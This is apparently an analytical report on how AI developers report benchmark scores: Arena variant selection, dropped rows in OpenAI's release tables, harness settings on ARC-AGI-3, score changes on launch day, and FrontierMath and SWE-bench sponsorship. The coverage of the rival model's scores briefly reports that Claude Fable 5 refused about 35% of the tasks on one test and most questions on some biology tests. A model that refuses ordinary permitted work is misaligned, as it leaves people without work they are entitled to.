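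### How much the best of 27 gains

A company that tests many variants and picks the one with the highest Arena score would raise its score even if the variants were all equally good. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so it lands somewhat above or below the model's true level by chance, and the highest score is likely to be one that landed above.

Suppose the luck in each score follows a normal distribution. A single variant then has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

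In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to LMArena twice under different names, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with 95% intervals of roughly 20 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 10 points. The table uses that figure.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
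|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

On the usual rating scale, a model with a 20-point lead would win only about 53% of its battles against the lower-rated one. But ratings on the leaderboard are so close together that four other models ranked between the two identical copies, which were 17 points apart. A lead that few users would notice can therefore move a model several places up the ranking.

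LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores for two copies of the same model, 1,069 and about 1,054, have overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of many scores exploits noise of this size.

LMArena's criticism of the researchers' simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated model variants of varying quality and reported that testing more of them raised the best score substantially. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how widely the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

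LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check supports this. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's estimate and a simple calculation based on the critics' experiment therefore both suggest that luck adds roughly 10 to 20 points, far less than 100.

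The operators also argued that the excess vanishes as new votes arrive. If a variant keeps 3,000 lucky votes and collects 3,000 new ones after release, its expected excess falls by half, and after 27,000 new votes a tenth remains. Their remedy was to mark a score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company could still test ten at once without having its score marked. The excess is also largest on launch day, when most of the press coverage appears.

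The two sides disagree most about real variants, which differ in quality. The Cohere team submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is probably too large to be due to luck alone. LMArena considers it useful to find the better version in this way. Its operators wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps companies optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

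That defence works if the company releases the version that won and if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. With Llama 4, Meta released a different model. Voters can also prefer charm to accuracy, so the variant that ranks highest on the Arena may not be the best at other work.

Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70% of its examples drawn from Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The researchers answered in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live leaderboard.

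LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it confirmed that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Both sides therefore accept that companies could test variants without the scores being published.

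The researchers recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private variants at a time. A limit of three would cut the average excess from about 20 points to about 8, by the arithmetic above. Publishing every score would do more, because readers could see how many variants a company had tested to get its best score.

### The rows in Astra's table

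Singh and colleagues pieced together a record of unpublished tests on the Arena, but no similar public record exists for release posts. Comparing successive posts from the same company partly makes up for this, because readers can see which benchmarks disappeared from the tables and ask why. OpenAI published four such posts in 2026: *Introducing GPT‑5.4* in March, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* in April, *GPT‑5.6* in July and the Astra post in September. Each cell in the table below gives the score of OpenAI's main model, then the best competitor score that OpenAI printed.

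| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 83.0% / none | 84.9% / 80.3% | Replaced by GDPval-AA: 1,748 / 1,760 | Missing |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% / none | 58.6% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 80.3% | Missing |
| Toolathlon | 54.6% / none | 55.6% / 48.8% | 58.0% / 61.7% | Missing |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1% / none | 35.4% / 22.9% | 83.0% / 87.8% (revised test) | 97.6% / 87.8% |

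GDPval was the first row of OpenAI's opening table in March. In July, OpenAI replaced it with Artificial Analysis' version, on which Anthropic's Fable 5 was slightly ahead. In September, the table included neither version, and OpenAI gave no reason.

Saturation is a plausible explanation. The score rose by only 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, well within the margin of error for 220 tasks. Since human graders often disagree, the practical maximum is probably some way below 100%. But OpenAI doesn't consistently leave out saturated benchmarks. Astra's table still includes GPQA Diamond at 96.0% and ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle test, at 98.5%, and OpenAI advertises in the post how many benchmarks Astra saturates.

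Slow grading may also have played a part. Professionals grade the original GDPval, and OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months. That wouldn't explain why OpenAI dropped GDPval-AA, which uses an AI judge. OpenAI may have disliked the result, but the Astra table does include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 4.5 points. In April, OpenAI listed GDPval-AA among the ten tests that make up that index. If the index still included it in September, the table reflected the GDPval-AA result, but only as part of an average.

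OpenAI's handling of SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, looks more like selective reporting. In March, when OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 only with its own earlier models, the benchmark was in the second row of the opening table. In April, OpenAI added competitors to that table and moved SWE-Bench Pro, which Claude Opus 4.7 led, to a longer table near the end of the post. The text reported that GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than "previous models", which was true of OpenAI's own models. By July, OpenAI's deficit had grown to almost 16 points, the largest in the post, and in September OpenAI removed the row.

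But one suspicious row doesn't establish a pattern. A fairer test is to take every benchmark in the July post for which OpenAI printed a competitor's score and one side was ahead, counting different versions of a test as one. Of these 24 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol trailed on eight, and OpenAI dropped four of those from the Astra post: GDPval-AA, SWE-Bench Pro, Toolathlon (which tests work with email, spreadsheets and similar tools) and GraphWalks (which tests work with very long inputs). Sol led on the other 16, and OpenAI dropped five of those.

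OpenAI dropped half of the tests its model had been losing and about a third of those it had been winning. Dropping nine tests at random would remove at least four from the losing group about one time in three. Selective reporting would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to distinguish from chance. Of the four tests in the losing group that OpenAI kept, Astra now leads on three and still trails on the Intelligence Index.

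The rows that OpenAI added count against the simplest form of the suspicion, that it removes every unflattering result. Humanity's Last Exam was missing from the July tables but returned in the September one, with tools allowed, even though Astra trailed all three Claude models in that row by at least six points.

Thirteen of the Astra post's 40 rows of scores include no competitor. Of the other 27, Astra leads on 21, ties on one and trails on five. OpenAI explains some of the missing scores. For example, it says Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions in three biology and chemistry tests. It gives no reason for leaving out Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini on the same tests, although the July post included competitors' scores on two of those tests, GeneBench Pro and LifeSciBench.

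The text of the post is more selective than the tables. It calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but a Claude model is ahead in three of the six rows of the coding table, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Those margins are too small to show that Claude is better, and Astra has clear leads in two of the other rows, so the claim is defensible as an overall judgement. But someone who read only the text would not learn that the results were close.

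OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by listing the benchmarks it dropped since its last release and giving a reason for each, as it did for the safety tests in the GPT-5.5 system card. The list would be short, and OpenAI could put the results for dropped benchmarks in an appendix so readers could check whether saturation was the reason.

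## How test settings change a reported score

A benchmark score depends on the test settings as well as the model, so two release posts can report scores on the same benchmark that measure different things. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) names the software used with each model. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index gave 67 to Astra in OpenAI's Codex and 70 to Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. OpenAI's own table lists Astra's 67 without mentioning Codex and has a dash in place of Fable 5.1's score.

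### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of a harness changing a score. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and rules by trying things. Models score better when they use fewer actions relative to a human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. The ARC Prize Foundation recruited about 500 members of the public to set the baseline.

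On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran both sets of tests itself, on games it doesn't release to the public.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
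| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses features the developer built to manage the model's memory. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9% comes from testing with the adapter.

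### What the harness changed

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained the two changes five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past actions and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

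OpenAI's version keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it summarises the record, which is called compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, these settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth of what it had been.

OpenAI argues that these settings reflect real use because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. Any developer can also turn them on. This is a good argument for anyone deciding whether to use the model, since few customers would choose to wipe an agent's memory after each step.

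ARC Prize used a standard harness to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into building software for a particular task, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In a test with Duke University that used a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

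OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games, so they don't have that problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI's July results by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now intends to publish both scores, since each measures something different.

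### Astra beside older models

The dispute is mostly about the comparison in OpenAI's release table, which puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Both lower scores come from the standard harness. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness but doesn't mention that the other models didn't.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage mixed the two harnesses. OpenAI had less excuse than TNW, because it had shown in July that the standard harness held Sol back. If the July settings also tripled Sol's score on the private games, Sol would score about 22%. Astra would still be far ahead, but OpenAI could have asked for that run and published the result.

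Opus 5 was also at a disadvantage because ARC Prize had little time to test it and ran it only at High effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Astra scored 54.8% at the same effort and with the same harness.

Other harnesses have helped Opus 5 too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run on 25 games in which Opus 5 could search a log of its moves and write its own programs, and it wrote 734. Strands Agents is advertising its own product, and a model that can write programs has an advantage over one that can only choose moves. But the result shows that the models can't account for all of a 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.

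Even the standard harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard instructions were reworded for the Claude Opus 4.8 test to invite models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Its testing policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000, so some older models may have reached the cap when they could still have made progress.

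The problem has continued since the launch. On 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same column as the old scores for Sol and Opus 5. It did not show which harness produced each score.

### Effort and attempts

OpenAI's policy of reporting "the maximum at any effort" can mix results from different runs, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score came from a run at High effort. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a different run, at Max effort, which scored 98.6%. Both results are true, but a customer can use only one effort setting at a time.

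The six adapter scores average 98.3%, so choosing the best adds 1.6 points. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so some of that gain may be due to chance. The gain is small because every score is near the maximum. On a test with scores in the middle of the range, choosing the best of six runs could easily change which of two closely matched models ranks first.

The number of attempts can matter more. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would increase Astra's lead from 32 points to 43. OpenAI published both scores for both models and used the single-attempt scores in its table, which is the right approach.

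Readers can't calculate a model's four-attempt score from its single-attempt score. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 96% of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved only 68.7%, because it kept failing the same hard tasks.

### Different versions of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. OpenAI, which has since abandoned the benchmark, and Anthropic differed in how many attempts they gave a model and which problems they included. In February 2025, Anthropic announced three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 62.3% for one attempt at all 500 problems and 63.7% without the 11 problems that didn't work on Anthropic's computers.

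Anthropic then let the model make several attempts at each problem, discarded any that broke the software's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose the best of the rest. That raised the score to 70.3%. The procedure doesn't use the hidden tests that decide the score, so a customer could do the same, at a higher price.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 three months later, it removed a planning tool from the harness and reported scores on all 500 problems. OpenAI was leaving out 23 problems that it couldn't run. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on the remaining 477, two days after Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500.

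If we count the 23 missing problems as failures, as OpenAI did in a note to its GPT-4.1 results, GPT-5's score falls to 71.5%. If GPT-5 had solved all of them, its score would be 76.1%. The published figures therefore don't show which model was better, although GPT-5 appeared to have a narrow lead.

### Tools, graders and rivals' scores

OpenAI's footnotes to the Astra tables show how many other choices go into a comparison:

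- On OSWorld 2.0, the scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access.
- On FrontierCode, a coding test, Astra received extra instructions, including advice to avoid unnecessary test files and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it adapted them from Codex and didn't optimise them for the test. Astra is within half a point of Claude Fable 5 on both versions, so even a small effect could change the order.
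- On ExploitGym, a hacking test, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. It says this made little difference because both models are fast.
- On HealthBench Professional, one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.4, graded every answer, including those from Anthropic's models.

Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code while it played, and Astra built small programs to read the board and plan routes. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

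OpenAI got its rivals' scores in several ways. It ran HealthBench itself. For OSWorld, it used scores that the benchmark's developers had reproduced, and it rejected the altered tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card. For BenchCAD, which OpenAI doesn't describe further, it accepted Claude scores that include three of Anthropic's modifications. So both companies adapt tests, and a reader can't tell whom the choices favoured without knowing how much each change moved the scores.

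The scores that OpenAI lists for Fable on ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to the older Opus 4.8. The evaluators gave separate results for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and tasks that the two models shared.

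### The scores that moved at launch

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies and found that several numbers had changed. The last column below comes from a copy of the post from 5 September, the day after Forlini's article.

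| Score in OpenAI's post | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

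The hallucination test measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities. In the first copy, Sol's rate was about three times Astra's, and by the evening it was nearly five times. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20.

A few questions could explain large changes in FrontierMath scores. The published percentages closely fit a test of 41 questions. If it has that many, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36.

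Other changes helped OpenAI's rivals or made Astra's progress look smaller. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%, and both gains remained on 5 September. Sol's higher ExploitBench score cut Astra's advantage over it from about seven times to just over three. Astra gained 0.2 points on a coding test. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6%, in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, to 99.9%, which matches a switch from the Max run to the High run.

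OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so the figures were its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also thought last-minute changes were normal. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said companies might be rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores.

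Noise could reasonably explain shifts of one or two points, but not a competitor's fall of nearly ten points or why OpenAI restored the original numbers. By 5 September every score in the table was back at its first value, which looks more like someone correcting a mistaken update. But the figures most flattering to Astra were online on the evening of the launch, when interest was highest. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI intended this.

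OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% ExploitBench score because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. After restoring it, OpenAI added a footnote calling the 5.5% an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score, which would have spared readers from having to reconcile these two accounts.

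### When the score is too low

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, the opposite of the inflation that critics of company benchmarks usually worry about. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. Taken at face value, that score means the model could hardly play the games, but some of the trouble was probably that it couldn't retain its own plans.

Astra's scores on the standard harness may reflect the same problem. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. One possible explanation is that the harness deletes private reasoning, so a model that does none loses nothing. Whatever the cause, the same harness can suit some models better than others.

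Underestimating a dangerous ability is a more serious mistake than overestimating it, because a company might release a model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's decision to lift the time limit on ExploitGym therefore makes sense as a safety measure, though it complicates the comparison with Claude.

A strong harness can also be the fairer test for buyers, as long as every model gets one. Artificial Analysis does roughly this when it tests each model in its developer's own coding agent. The result then depends partly on the quality of the agent, as will the customer's experience. A common harness is better for comparing the models' capability under identical conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* describes such a comparison by Epoch AI, which used the same software and maximum effort for every model.

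### Comparing two scores

To compare two scores, a reader needs at least the information below for both models. The example uses the closest match available between Astra and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Semi-private games | Semi-private games |
| Harness and tools | Standard, no added tools | Standard, no added tools |
| Effort | High | High |
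| Attempts | One run | One run |
| Tester and grader | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Date | September 2026 | July 2026 |
| Score | 54.8% | 30.2% |

With these settings matched, Astra leads by about 25 points. In OpenAI's release table, the lead is about 70.

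## Who pays for, owns and retires benchmarks

Two companies' scores can be misleading to compare, even when measured under identical settings, if one company had some power over the test. A company that pays for a benchmark can attach conditions, such as secrecy about its role. One that sees the questions can train on them or use them to guide development. One that designs the benchmark decides what counts as success, and one that others follow can persuade them to abandon a test by declaring it finished.

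| Benchmark | Who paid | Who designed it | Who can see the questions | Who called it finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, after a pilot that the investor Nat Friedman funded | Epoch AI, with technical help from OpenAI | Epoch AI; OpenAI sees most of them | OpenAI called the hardest part saturated in September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | University researchers wrote the original; OpenAI selected 500 problems | Anyone | OpenAI, in February 2026 |
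| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | Scale AI | Anyone, for the 731 public tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in 2026 |
| GDPval | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anyone, for 220 of the 1,320 tasks | Nobody, but OpenAI dropped it from its release tables |

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

The nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original mathematics problems, most of which take a specialist hours to solve. It kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Epoch AI didn't disclose then that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

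Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, which thanked the company for its support, appeared about seven hours before the o3 livestream, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. During the livestream, OpenAI's Mark Chen reported that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, while every other model on the market scored below 2%.

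In a January 2025 post, an Epoch AI contractor complained that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep the questions secret, though OpenAI, the sponsor, already had them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, but had told only some.

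Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Gary Marcus called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus also asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI's Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all".

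Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company that promises not to train on the problems can still gain much of the benefit of having them. With the questions and answers, it can run the test on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. McAleese's denial covers this use too, and there was little time for it between the writing of the problems and o3's debut, but outsiders cannot verify the denial.

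### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's result. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or the gap may come from the choice of problems, since OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290.

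The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems solved 45 of them. If all 180 were among the 290, it would have scored 15.5% on the larger set even if it had failed every other problem.

Computing power and changes to the model are more likely explanations. Chen had said in December that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do much more computation on each answer. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou later said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, so the company hadn't hidden that the settings mattered, but the score people remembered came from a system that customers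 couldn't buy.

None of this suggests that o3 had memorised the answers. A model trained on the solutions would probably have scored far above 25%.

### What the held-out problems show

Epoch AI's main safeguard was a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive. Besiroglu cited this set in his apology, but Epoch AI hadn't finished it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was genuine but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

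By March 2026, Epoch AI could compare the two groups of problems directly. OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and had seen nothing of the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

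| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. This is reassuring, but the test is weak. By the standard formula, the ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to one of more than 20 points. The held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 are also less secure than those in Tier 4, because a company that has the questions can pay its own mathematicians to answer them.

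GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 is better evidence. Tier 4 has 41 private problems after corrections, so OpenAI's figure of 97.6% means Astra solved all but one. Epoch AI had removed seven private problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain, provided it hasn't since shared any with OpenAI. Astra must have solved at least 12 of these, so access to the solutions can't account for its score.

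### Errors, saturation and a successor

FrontierMath's own errors turned out to be a bigger problem than its sponsor's access. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The errors probably went uncorrected for a year and a half partly because the questions were secret, so few mathematicians could see them and report mistakes.

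OpenAI paid Epoch AI for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Even so, a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, led the corrected version when it came out.

OpenAI now describes Tier 4 as saturated. Epoch AI still calls the tier's problems exceptionally difficult, which is true for people, but it had already begun to consider other kinds of benchmark. In May, its researcher Greg Burnham argued that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one familiar feature: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or the assumption that human experts do better than the models.

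Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published two days before Astra's launch, does not rely on that last assumption. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems by Paul Erdős that he considered important and hard. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. The questions are public, and no sponsor could have received the answers because nobody had them.

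Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Epoch AI got Astra to solve five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It left those results out of the score, so the 3% reflects what Astra can do on a small budget, not the limit of AI. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which Epoch AI records as solving many of the remaining problems. Later models may have been trained on those proofs, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still open at their training cutoffs.

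### The life of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI influenced SWE-bench Verified by selecting its problems and later telling other companies to stop using them. University researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

Some SWE-bench tasks were vague, and some tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a safety reason for wanting a reliable test: the ability to do software engineering independently was a key part of one risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Scores on the benchmark then became a standard feature of release posts across the industry.

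On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI staff examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features the task hadn't requested.

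That rate applies only to problems that o3 found hard, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The audit identified about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that could solve none of these would score at most about 84%, and the record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Much of the apparent slowdown in progress may therefore have come from the test.

OpenAI's evidence of contamination is more troubling. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution almost word for word from its ID number alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled solutions in detail. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish a contamination rate for each model, so we can't tell which model's score benefited most.

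OpenAI was retiring a benchmark on which a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record at 80.9%. That is a reason to look closely at OpenAI's evidence, which holds up fairly well. OpenAI included examples that anyone can compare with the public code, and it acknowledged that its own model was contaminated too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode

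OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI, as the replacement. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A few months after the recommendation, OpenAI retracted it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI pipeline found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found them in 249.

Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3%, which it couldn't have done if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some faulty tests accept incomplete work, while others impose strict requirements that a model may guess or remember. The errors may have raised some scores and lowered others, and only rescoring every model on the sound tasks would show whether they changed the ranking.

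The audit may explain why OpenAI removed SWE-Bench Pro from its September release table. The timing is still awkward, because a company has more reason to examine a test on which it trails its competitors, even when the faults it finds are real.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin. Version 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades a code change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. This is closer to what an employer wants than a hidden test that requires one function name, but it gives more discretion to whoever turns maintainers' standards into scores. OpenAI had already used the earlier version for Astra, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% on the new one for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Cognition needs good models from these companies and its agent competes with theirs, so it isn't a neutral owner either.

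### Benchmark makers with customers and sponsors

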